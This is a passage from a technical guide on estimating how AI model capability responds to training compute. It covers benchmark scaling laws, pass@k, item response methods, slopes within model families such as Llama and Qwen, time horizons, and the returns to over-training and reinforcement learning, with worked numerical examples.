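| 10% | 2.303 | 0.46 | 23.4% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.14 | 64.6% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.021 | 93.6% |

The gain in points per unit of ln C is α·Q·(−ln Q), which peaks at a score of 1/e, or about 37 percent. When Q is close to 1, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − Q, so the error rate falls approximately as a power of compute, with exponent α. If α is 0.2, a tenfold increase in compute removes roughly 37 percent of the remaining errors.

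The direct law therefore has no ceiling below 100 percent, whereas the floor in the loss law capped the score at 92 percent in the earlier worked example. Krajewski and colleagues assume that unlimited compute would produce perfect accuracy, but they also offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mislabelled questions.

### When a model gets several attempts

Benchmarks in mathematics and programming often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how it depends on compute. They used checkpoints of eight Pythia models, spanning about five orders of magnitude in compute, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Their law adds a floor to the direct equation:

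−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α).

All three constants vary with k. On GSM8K, α rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, while E₀ fell from about 2 to almost zero by 100 attempts. Krajewski and colleagues also found that −ln(pass@k) falls more steeply with compute in programming when a model gets more attempts. A compute elasticity for this sort of benchmark is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

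With the floor E₀, the elasticity is α·(−ln(pass@k) − E₀). Suppose a model solves 2 percent of the problems in one attempt, so −ln(pass@1) = −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.91. With α = 0.121 and E₀ = 2, the elasticity is 0.121 × 1.91 ≈ 0.23. Forgetting to subtract the floor would give 0.47, about twice the right answer. This is the same mistake as applying the exponent of reducible loss to total loss.

The fitted floor, E₀ = 2, is suspect because it would cap the single-attempt score at e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. But the errors Krajewski and colleagues report for GSM8K imply that their largest models scored nearly 60 percent. The floor therefore reflects the Pythia models, or the limited range of their scores, rather than the difficulty of the benchmark.

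Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how far such a law can extrapolate, by predicting the score of the largest Pythia model from smaller ones. With up to 100 attempts, the predictions became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30.

Their results also give some evidence against leaving loss out. They predicted pass@k from the probability that a model gave to a set of worked solutions, which is closely related to loss on the task. This worked about as well as predicting it from compute. The fitted constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, whereas the constants of the compute law were stable only over the last factor of 30 to 300. They did not test forecasting those probabilities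 from compute, so the results show that the link from the probabilities to pass@k can be stable, but not that the full two-stage prediction would be as accurate.

### Building the score from individual questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions of varying difficulty, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* models the questions separately. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. Each model has an ability θ, and each question j has a difficulty z_j and a steepness d_j. The probability of a right answer is

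p_j = σ(d_j·(θ − z_j)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from before, and the predicted score is the average of p_j over all questions. The fits covered 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, θ = a·ln C + b, with a and b specific to each group of models.

Differentiating the average gives

gain in score per unit of ln C = a × the average of d_j·p_j·(1 − p_j),

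and dividing by the score gives the elasticity. Take two invented benchmarks on which a model scores 50 percent, with a = 0.5 and every d_j equal to 1. On one, the model has a 50 percent chance on every question, so the average of p_j·(1 − p_j) is 0.25 and the elasticity is 0.5 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.25. On the other, it has a 90 percent chance on half the questions and a 10 percent chance on the rest. The average is then 0.09, and the elasticity is 0.09.

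The model's ability grows equally fast in both cases. The elasticities differ almost threefold because the first benchmark has many questions at the edge of the model's ability. This suggests that a jump can also arise when all the questions are about equally hard, because a model then starts to solve them all at around the same amount of compute.

The straight line in log compute agrees with the capability index of Ho and colleagues, but conflicts with the shrinking gains in log-odds that result from combining a loss floor with a sigmoid link. After estimating each question's difficulty from existing models' answers, the method needs only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's ability. But the main results use the probability that a model gives to the correct option, so they may not hold for accuracy.

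### A test for choosing between the two routes

The following procedure decides whether to go through loss:

1. Group the models by training data, and measure every model's loss on the same text and its score with the same prompts and number of attempts. If models from different data mixtures have different scores at equal loss, reject the shared link and treat each mixture separately.
2. Within one mixture, plot score against loss. Remove runs within about 5 points of chance, and check that the remaining scores cover a wide range and do not change direction.
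3. Set aside the largest runs, and fit both routes to the others.
4. Predict the scores of the runs set aside, and use the route with the smaller error. If the errors are similar, calculate the elasticity both ways and report the range. If both are large, don't report an elasticity for that benchmark.

The invented benchmark can illustrate the last two steps. Its scores were 21.7 percent at 10^22 FLOP and 47.3 percent at 10^23, so −ln Q falls from 1.528 to 0.749, a ratio of 0.490. The direct law's exponent is then −log₁₀(0.490) ≈ 0.31. Beyond those two runs, the routes predict:

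| Training compute (FLOP) | Score through loss | Score from the direct law | Elasticity through loss | Elasticity from the direct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 66.6% | 69.3% | 0.095 | 0.114 |
| 10^25 | 77.5% | 83.5% | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 10^26 | 83.3% | 91.6% | 0.022 | 0.027 |

A single run held out at 10^24 FLOP would barely distinguish the two routes, because their predictions differ by 2.7 points and a score near 68 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points. Several held-out runs, or one with far more compute, would be a better test. The elasticities at 10^24 FLOP differ by a fifth, which gives an idea of the uncertainty that remains when both routes pass.

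## Estimate the elasticity directly within model families

Fitting a score to loss or compute requires many runs trained on the same data, and usually only a developer has these. Outsiders have released models, with benchmark results and, for some, estimates of training compute. They can relate capability to compute across these models without estimating the loss floor or the link between loss and score, but the models differ in much more than compute.

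### Why the recipe must stay the same

The line I = k·ln C + b relates the capability index I to compute C, and the constant b reflects the quality of the training recipe. Developers have improved their recipes while increasing compute, so larger runs tend to have a higher b. If b rises by δ on average per unit of ln C, a line fitted to all the models has a slope of k + δ, which overstates the effect of compute by δ.

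For example, an older model might use 10^24 FLOP and score 1.50 on the index, while a newer one uses 10^25 FLOP and scores 2.20. The line between them has a slope of 0.70/2.30 ≈ 0.30. If the newer recipe added 0.30 points, compute contributed the other 0.40 and k is 0.17. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from compute and how much from the recipe.

Ho and colleagues fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate and got a k of 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24. They warn that this estimate is probably too high, for the reason above. The narrow interval does not rule out this bias, because it reflects only how precisely the data determine the slope, which may still include effects other than that of compute.

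Adding the release date to the regression is an imperfect remedy. Ho and colleagues found a gain of 0.37 points a year at constant compute, which they equate to a 20-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for the same capability. These figures imply k = 0.37/ln 20 ≈ 0.12, little more than half the estimate without dates. Compute and release date rise together, so the regression has little information to separate their effects. A date term also assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "clearly false".

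In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed the log-odds of MMLU-Pro benchmark scores on log compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They controlled for developer and date by including separate constants for ten major developers, for groups of smaller ones and for three release periods. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, or 0.34 per unit of ln C. At a score of 50 percent, that is an elasticity of 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17.

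These constants cannot remove the large differences between models that one company released in the same period. Among the major developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th, even after both adjustments. The remaining bias could also be downward. If companies put their most efficient recipes into small models, b falls as compute rises and the fitted slope is too low. Mertens and colleagues found some sign that developers of smaller models get more from their compute, but it was not statistically significant.

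### Slopes on a capability index

Within a model family, b is the same for every model, so the slope of capability against ln C is k itself. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. Three families had enough data, all from Meta and each with four models:

| Family | k | Index points from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 |
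| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.168 | 0.39 |

Ho and colleagues could not explain the low value for LLaMA 3.1. As far as they know, Meta did not distil its smaller models, so they kept the family in the average.

The gap of 0.08 between the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 slopes could be chance. Suppose four models are evenly spaced in ln C over a 50-fold range of compute, and each index score has a random error of about 0.1 points. Each slope then has a standard error of about 0.034, and the difference between two such slopes has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of 0.08 would not be unusual.

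The spread of the three slopes gives another estimate of the uncertainty. Their mean has a standard error of 0.024. With only three values, a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side, from about 0.06 to 0.27, which includes the 0.22 from the regression across all models. The slopes alone are therefore weak evidence that mixing recipes biases the estimate. The main reason to use families is that recipes are known to have improved as compute grew.

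The choice matters for the figure of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per unit of ln C, which Cunningham and colleagues got from a regression across models. The two models that fix the ECI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version. One point on their scale is therefore worth about 24 or 29 ECI points, and the slopes convert as follows:

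| Method | k on the original scale | ECI points per unit of ln C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of three families | 0.168 | 4.0 to 4.9 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 5.2 to 6.5 |

The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, but it suggests that the 6.5 includes some improvement in recipes. If we used the family slope in Cunningham and colleagues' model and left the other terms unchanged, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 20 to 25 percent, instead of 15, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

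### Slopes on the time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the family method to the time horizon, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points, each pairing one model with one source for its horizon.

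They fitted

ln(horizon) = constant for each group + ε·ln C,

where a group is one family measured in one way. The constants absorb differences in level between families and benchmarks, so only changes within a group affect the slope. Suppose one group's horizon rises from 1 to 3 minutes between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and another's rises from 4 to 11 minutes between 10^24 and 10^25. Their elasticities are 0.48 and 0.44, and the shared slope is 0.46. A single line through all four points would give 0.52, because the second group also has a better recipe.

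With raw training compute, the shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation within groups, but the points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The smallest model was therefore trained on far more tokens per parameter than the largest, and the extra compute for larger models was not split optimally between parameters and tokens.

Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. They used the Chinchilla law to calculate each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, and then found the least compute that could reach the same loss. The next table repeats the calculation for Llama 3.1, assuming 15.6 trillion training tokens for every size. It uses both the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and the corrected ones:

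| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Optimal equivalent, published constants | Optimal equivalent, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 70 billion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 51 | 90 | 270 |

The adjustment widens the range of compute, so the same growth in the time horizon implies a smaller elasticity. It lowers the elasticity estimated between the smallest and largest Llama models by 13 percent with the published constants and by 30 percent with the corrected ones. An error in a loss law can therefore affect even an estimate that uses loss for nothing else.

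After the adjustment, R² rose to 0.949 and the elasticity was about 0.454. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. This figure applies when developers split compute between parameters and tokens equally well at every size.

The high R² is weaker evidence for a common slope than it looks. If half the groups had an elasticity of 0.35 and the other half 0.56, with the same spread of compute and no noise, a fit with a shared slope of 0.455 would still have an R² of 0.949. The 30 points are also weaker evidence than 30 independent ones would be, since many are the same model measured on different benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues note that they had only two families and do not consider the result decisive.

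### Signs that the elasticity falls with compute

Some levelling off remained after the adjustment. To allow for it, Whitfill and colleagues replaced ln C with (C^ρ − 1)/ρ, which approaches ln C as ρ approaches zero:

ln(horizon) = constant for each group + β·(C^ρ − 1)/ρ.

Differentiating with respect to ln C gives an elasticity of β·C^ρ. If ρ is zero, the elasticity is β at every scale, and if ρ is negative, it falls as compute grows. The fitted ρ was negative, and R² rose to 0.972. For illustration, a ρ of −0.05 would cut the elasticity by 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, and by 37 percent over the four orders of magnitude the data cover.

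An extra parameter always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it, so a higher R² doesn't prove that the elasticity falls. But this parameter removed almost half of the remaining variation, which is too large a reduction to dismiss. The strength of the evidence also depends on the constants used in the compute adjustment. For Llama, the corrected Chinchilla constants would straighten the curve less than the published ones, so the sign of falling returns would be stronger.

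The time horizons could also be the problem. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of them from benchmark scores, and scores flatten as models approach a benchmark's ceiling. If the conversion from scores to horizons doesn't fully correct for this, the largest models will appear to gain less from compute than they do. The horizons measured directly on METR's tasks avoid this problem but cover only Llama.

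Whether the elasticity is constant or falling has a large effect on long forecasts. If compute growth slows as OpenAI projects, a one-week time horizon arrives two years later than the past trend implies with a constant elasticity, and seven years later with the falling one.

### Comparing the two estimates

Ho and colleagues' link between the index and the time horizon turns each k into a time-horizon elasticity of 3.69k:

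| Source of k | k | Implied elasticity of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Mean of three families | 0.168 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The Qwen value comes from a separate analysis in which Ho and colleagues allowed distilled models. The mean of the original three families gives 0.62, about 37 percent above the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues found. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 0.44. The fairest comparison uses the same two families as Whitfill and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their average k is 0.135, which implies 0.50.

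Two research teams using different statistical methods found that, within a model family, ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by roughly three to four. Their agreement makes it unlikely that either estimate comes from a simple mistake. The regression across all models implies a factor of more than six.

The agreement between the two estimates is much weaker evidence that the true value is close to 0.45. Both rely on LLaMA 3.1 and METR's time-horizon data. The close match between 0.44 and 0.454 is also partly luck, because Ho and colleagues used raw compute. Applying the 13 percent reduction from the published Chinchilla constants would lower their figure for LLaMA 3.1 to about 0.39.

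The slope of 3.69 is another weak point. Ho and colleagues fitted it to models from many developers, using about 60 percent of the models in METR's data and keeping the rest for validation. Some newer models may have had extra training aimed at long software tasks, which would have raised their horizons faster than their general capability. In that case, 3.69 would be too steep for models that share a recipe, and the conversion would reintroduce the recipe differences that the family method kept out of k. Measuring the horizon of every model in a family directly would avoid this.

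### Faults to look for in a family

Distillation can hide a large part of the effect of compute. Suppose two models differ 100-fold in compute and the true k is 0.168, so they should be 0.77 points apart. If learning from a larger model is equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute for the smaller one, the smaller model gains 0.27 points, which shrinks the gap to 0.50 and lowers the measured k to 0.11. A fivefold benefit is modest compared with that of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that, according to Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute.

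It isn't always clear which models have this fault. Whitfill and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5 partly because they believed that distillation and differences in data quality were minimal, but Ho and colleagues had to relax their rule against distilled models to include the same family. If Ho and colleagues are right that the family is distilled, 0.454 is probably too low. Developers often don't disclose how they trained their small models, so it is safest to report the slope with and without any doubtful family.

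Scores close to chance also flatten the slope. Whitfill and colleagues left out the smallest Qwen model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, because even the next size up scored close to chance.

None of the model families comes from the companies with the strongest models, which is the largest gap in the evidence. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter says data is scarce because developers of closed models disclose little about compute and put less effort into small models. Epoch AI also prioritizes testing frontier models, so its results for small ones are incomplete. Applying 0.168 or 0.454 to a frontier company assumes that its models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's or Alibaba's open models.

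### The best attainable score at each level of compute

An analyst can also let recipes vary and estimate the best score that any recipe achieves with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined about 5,000 existing models with more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. Most had gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason better, so they matched each model to its base model's pretraining compute.

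The highest observed score would be a poor estimate of what is attainable, because one freak result could set it. They instead estimated the 98th percentile with an S-shaped curve,

S = y₀ + h·σ(a + β·log₁₀ C),

where y₀ is the floor, h the height of the curve and σ the sigmoid function from before. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. The curve therefore settles where about 2 percent of models lie above it.

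Differentiating with respect to ln C and dividing by S gives the elasticity of the attainable score:

ε = β·h·σ·(1 − σ)/(2.303·S).

The 2.303 is ln 10, which converts from base-10 to natural logarithms. With invented values of y₀ = 0.10, h = 0.70 and β = 1.2, the curve reaches S = 0.45 at its midpoint, where σ = 0.5. The elasticity there is 1.2 × 0.70 × 0.25/(2.303 × 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking what share of models from the next period fell below them. That share differed from the intended 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped only moderately. The curves were stable over time on most benchmarks, with mathematics the main exception.

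This elasticity measures something different from k. It is useful to someone who has a compute budget, can choose any known recipe and wants to know what more compute would make possible. It matches the elasticity within a family only if the best recipes work equally well, and are equally widely used, at every scale. The curve will be too flat if developers apply their best post-training mainly to small models, and too steep if they reserve it for large ones. Fitting each period separately limits the effect of newer methods but does not solve this problem.

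Zhang and colleagues' data offer some support for using a single capability index. When they reduced the six benchmarks to a few statistical components, three accounted for about 95 percent of the variation, but only one rose clearly with compute.

### Repeating the estimate on the revised index

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a new way of calculating the ECI, according to its *Our latest work*. The new method uses Bayesian statistics to give a range of plausible values for each model's score instead of a single best fit. *AI software progress*, which lists Epoch AI's research on the subject, shows no new family slopes since the change, so the mean of 0.168 is still on the older scale.

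Anyone with the full output of the new statistical model could easily repeat the calculation. The output consists of thousands of draws, each a complete set of plausible scores for the AI models. For each draw, one would fit a line to a family's scores against ln C. The middle 90 percent of the slopes across all draws would be the interval for k. Using each AI model's published interval separately would ignore errors that the models share. For example, if the index overrates a whole family by three points, the slope doesn't change.

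Small models may be harder to include than before. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent, which weak models may not have. Without its small models, a family covers a narrower range of compute and its slope is less certain. Any new k should also be reported with the date of the index because, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the two fixed points of the scale may change, which would rescale every k.

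## Adjust the elasticity for compute scale and training recipe

A slope measured on Meta's or Alibaba's open models applies to another company's models only if a better recipe shifts the line relating capability to compute without changing its steepness. The slope must also hold at the larger scale, after allowing for the shrinking reducible share of the loss and the flattening of benchmark scores. Several common features of training break these conditions, either by changing the true elasticity or by distorting only the measured one.

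### Methods that change the slope

An improvement that saves the same fraction of compute at every scale leaves the elasticity alone. If the saving grows with scale, the line gets steeper. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained models with up to 29 million parameters on the same web text, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the best runs:

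transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

According to Epoch AI, the transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The two equations give similar figures, and extending them shows how far the lines diverge:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's reducible loss (nats) | LSTM's reducible loss at equal compute | Extra compute the LSTM needs to match |
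|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.47 | 3.93 | 6 times |
| 10^17 | 2.26 | 2.88 | 37 times |
| 10^23 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 7,900 times |

One percent more compute lowers the transformer's reducible loss by 0.093 percent. The LSTM needs 0.093/0.067 ≈ 1.39 percent more compute for the same reduction. The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows by 0.39 percent for each one percent increase in compute, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase.

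If both networks get the same benchmark score at the same loss, the transformer's compute elasticity of capability at that loss is also 39 percent higher. So no single compute elasticity covers both recipes. An analyst who measured the elasticity on LSTMs and added a constant efficiency gain for the transformer would underestimate the returns to scaling transformers.

The opposite mistake is to count the tilt twice. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers whose compute grows with the frontier but whose design stays fixed. Their efficiency seems to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve when measured against ordinary transformers. One can describe the series with the transformer's slope and a constant efficiency, or with the LSTM's slope and a growing efficiency. Combining the transformer's steeper slope with the growing efficiency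 credits the same gain to both compute and algorithms.

The rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens is also part of the recipe. Under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, ten times the compute meant a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute this split requires, assuming the published Chinchilla law is correct. Their formula implies that switching to the best split saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at 10^21 and 7.3 at 10^23. By the same equations, the elasticity of reducible loss weakens from −0.149 at 10^19 FLOP to −0.098 at 10^23 under Kaplan's split, but stays at −0.154 under the best split.

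They combined these changes with smaller ones and extrapolated a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Moving to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 846, and rebalancing towards more data contributes a factor of almost 10. Together, these two changes account for 91 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is much weaker than the experiments. Epoch AI objects that the runs stop near 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the result depends on extending the lines by about five orders of magnitude. A later revision of the paper lowers the total gain at the 2023 frontier from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. It also shows that, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the new figure would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger. The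 LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent far less effort on learning how to scale them, and poor settings at larger sizes would make their line too flat.

For comparisons between modern models, the more useful result may be that most improvements barely changed the scaling exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made to transformers since 2017, the exponent only fell from 0.093 to 0.089. A difference that small means the efficiency gain from the four changes grows by about 11 percent per tenfold increase in compute. It is therefore a reasonable first assumption that two transformers that differ in such details have the same exponent, though these experiments did not cover changes in training data or post-training.

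### Over-trained models

Gadre and colleagues found that over-training (using a smaller model and more tokens than is optimal) hardly changes the loss exponent as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N, stays fixed.

The reason follows from the Chinchilla law. Since C = 6ND, a fixed ratio gives N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). Parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute. If the exponents α and β are equal, substituting these into the law gives

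L = E + K·C^(−α/2), with K = 6^(α/2)·(A·M^(α/2) + B·M^(−α/2)).

The ratio M appears only in K, so on a log-log plot of reducible loss, over-training moves the line up without changing its slope. When α and β differ slightly, the slope lies between α/2 and β/2. The corrected Chinchilla exponents put these at 0.174 and 0.183, so the ratio hardly affects the slope.

Suppose α is 1/3 and a developer uses 32 times the best ratio of tokens to parameters, for example 640 instead of 20. K then rises by a factor of (32^(1/6) + 32^(−1/6))/2 ≈ 1.17. This makes the reducible loss 17 percent higher at every scale, the same increase that losing 61 percent of the compute would cause. The exponent is still 1/6, but the elasticity of total loss gets slightly stronger, from −0.015 to −0.017 at 10^24 FLOP under Liu and Gore's fit, because reducible loss is a larger share of the total.

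Gadre and colleagues tested the prediction on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. They forecast its loss to within 0.7 percent from runs that together used about 1/300 of its compute. The pattern broke down at the low extreme of 5 tokens per parameter. In later tests by Videau and colleagues, the most accurate forecasts came from fitting a separate power law for each ratio of tokens to parameters. This supports a power law at a fixed ratio but allows the exponent to vary somewhat between ratios.

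The main risk is a ratio that changes with model size. For example, if a model trained with 10^22 FLOP at 32 times the best ratio is compared with one trained with 10^24 FLOP at the best ratio, their reducible losses under the same fit are 0.432 and 0.171 nats. The slope between them is ln(0.432/0.171)/ln 100 ≈ 0.20, about a fifth higher than the true exponent of 0.167. Whitfill and colleagues' conversion to optimal compute removes this error if the loss law is right.

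### Running out of new text

These calculations all assume that developers can keep finding new training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year while compute for pre-training grows fourfold. Pre-training is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

If the supply of tokens is fixed, the data term in the Chinchilla law, B/D^β, stays constant and in effect adds to the irreducible loss. Under Liu and Gore's fit, parameters and data each account for 0.085 nats of reducible loss in an optimal run at 10^24 FLOP. If compute then grows a hundredfold and all of the increase goes into a larger model, the elasticity of total loss at the new scale is −0.003, compared with −0.007 if there were enough new text.

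Real models can do worse than this. Kim and colleagues limited the training data to 200 million tokens and spent more compute by repeating the text or enlarging the model. With too many repetitions, the loss rose because the models overfit the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million. In both cases more compute made the model worse, so the elasticity of capability was negative.

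Most of this failure came from the recipe. Weight decay is a setting that discourages large parameter values and so limits overfitting. After raising it to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models, and retuning the learning rate and number of repetitions, they found that loss fell steadily with size:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent of 1.02 looks like spectacular returns next to Chinchilla's 0.34, but it describes a fast approach to a high floor. The models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters both read the text eight times, so their compute is proportional to their size. Between them, the elasticity of total loss falls from −0.024 to −0.010. For a model ten times larger than the second, the equation predicts −0.001.

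The floor also depends on the method. Kim and colleagues trained several models with 300 million parameters and averaged their outputs, instead of training one larger model. Averaging three models gave a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size, and with better settings the limit for many such models was 3.27. These experiments used very little text by frontier standards, so the numbers won't transfer. But E will probably still need to be fitted again once training starts repeating data, because a floor estimated with unlimited fresh text is too low for that recipe.

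### Returns to reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for RL as for pre-training. But RL compute has grown quickly, increasing more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

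Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve in RL compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)·s, with s = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling. The variable s is the share of the possible gain achieved so far, and it reaches one half when C equals C_mid. B sets the steepness. Differentiating with respect to ln C and dividing by R gives the elasticity of the score to RL compute:

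ε_RL = B·(A − R₀)·s·(1 − s)/R.

Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 and a steepness of about 2. With an invented starting score of 0.31, the formula gives:

| RL compute | Share of possible gain | Score | Elasticity to RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_mid/3 | 10% | 34% | 0.16 |
| C_mid | 50% | 46% | 0.33 |
| 3 × C_mid | 90% | 58% | 0.09 |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% | 61% | 0.01 |

Within a 30-fold increase in compute, the elasticity doubles and then falls almost to zero. A value from the middle of the curve is therefore of very little use for predicting the effect of the next tenfold increase.

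The ceiling changes with the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the final layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short experiment would have made the 14,000-token limit look better. With a stable recipe, however, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted its results up to 100,000.

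It is hard to tell how close a run is to its ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute to two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fits were often nearly identical over the range of the data. When the runs continued to almost twice the compute, the one trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best performance at each level of compute in the computer game Craftax did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. An RL elasticity should therefore be reported with the range of compute it was measured over, and any extrapolation should include forecasts from both curves.

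### How pre-training changes the returns to RL

The two kinds of training also interact. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study this cheaply. They pre-trained small transformers on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied RL on chess puzzles with known solutions. Their law for the share of puzzles solved in one attempt is

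R = f(L) + g·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref),

where L is the pre-training loss, C_RL is RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The slope g is the gain from ten times the RL compute, and it increased with the number of pre-training tokens and, more weakly, with model size. So RL experiments on weakly pre-trained models will tend to underestimate what RL adds to stronger ones. The law holds only well below the ceiling, since models that had nearly solved the easy puzzles showed smaller slopes.

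Models with lower pre-training loss did better after RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute increased. This suggests that RL need not break the link between loss and capability. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a one-billion-parameter language model, stopped at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. This evidence covers only small models and two subjects.

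RL's optimal share of the compute budget rose as total compute grew, from 5 to 32 percent for the chess model with 20 million parameters. If frontier developers follow the same pattern, RL compute grows faster than pre-training compute, and any estimate that leaves out RL compute is biased.

### Which compute to count

For small changes, capability growth is the sum of the two contributions:

growth in ln Y = ε_pre × growth in ln C_pre + ε_RL × growth in ln C_RL.

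Suppose ε_pre is 0.45 and ε_RL is 0.10. If both kinds of compute grow in proportion, the elasticity to total training compute is 0.55. Now suppose pre-training compute grows tenfold while RL compute grows a hundredfold. The natural log of capability rises by 0.45 × 2.30 + 0.10 × 4.61 ≈ 1.50. Dividing by the log growth in pre-training compute alone gives 1.50/2.30 ≈ 0.65, which overstates both the pre-training elasticity of 0.45 and the total elasticity of 0.55.

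Adding the RL compute to the total removes most of this error. If RL started at 3.75 percent of pre-training compute, total compute grows 13-fold and the estimate is 0.58. The remaining error comes from RL's growing share of the compute. Leaving out RL compute can also make the slope too flat, if a company gives its small models proportionally more RL than its large ones.

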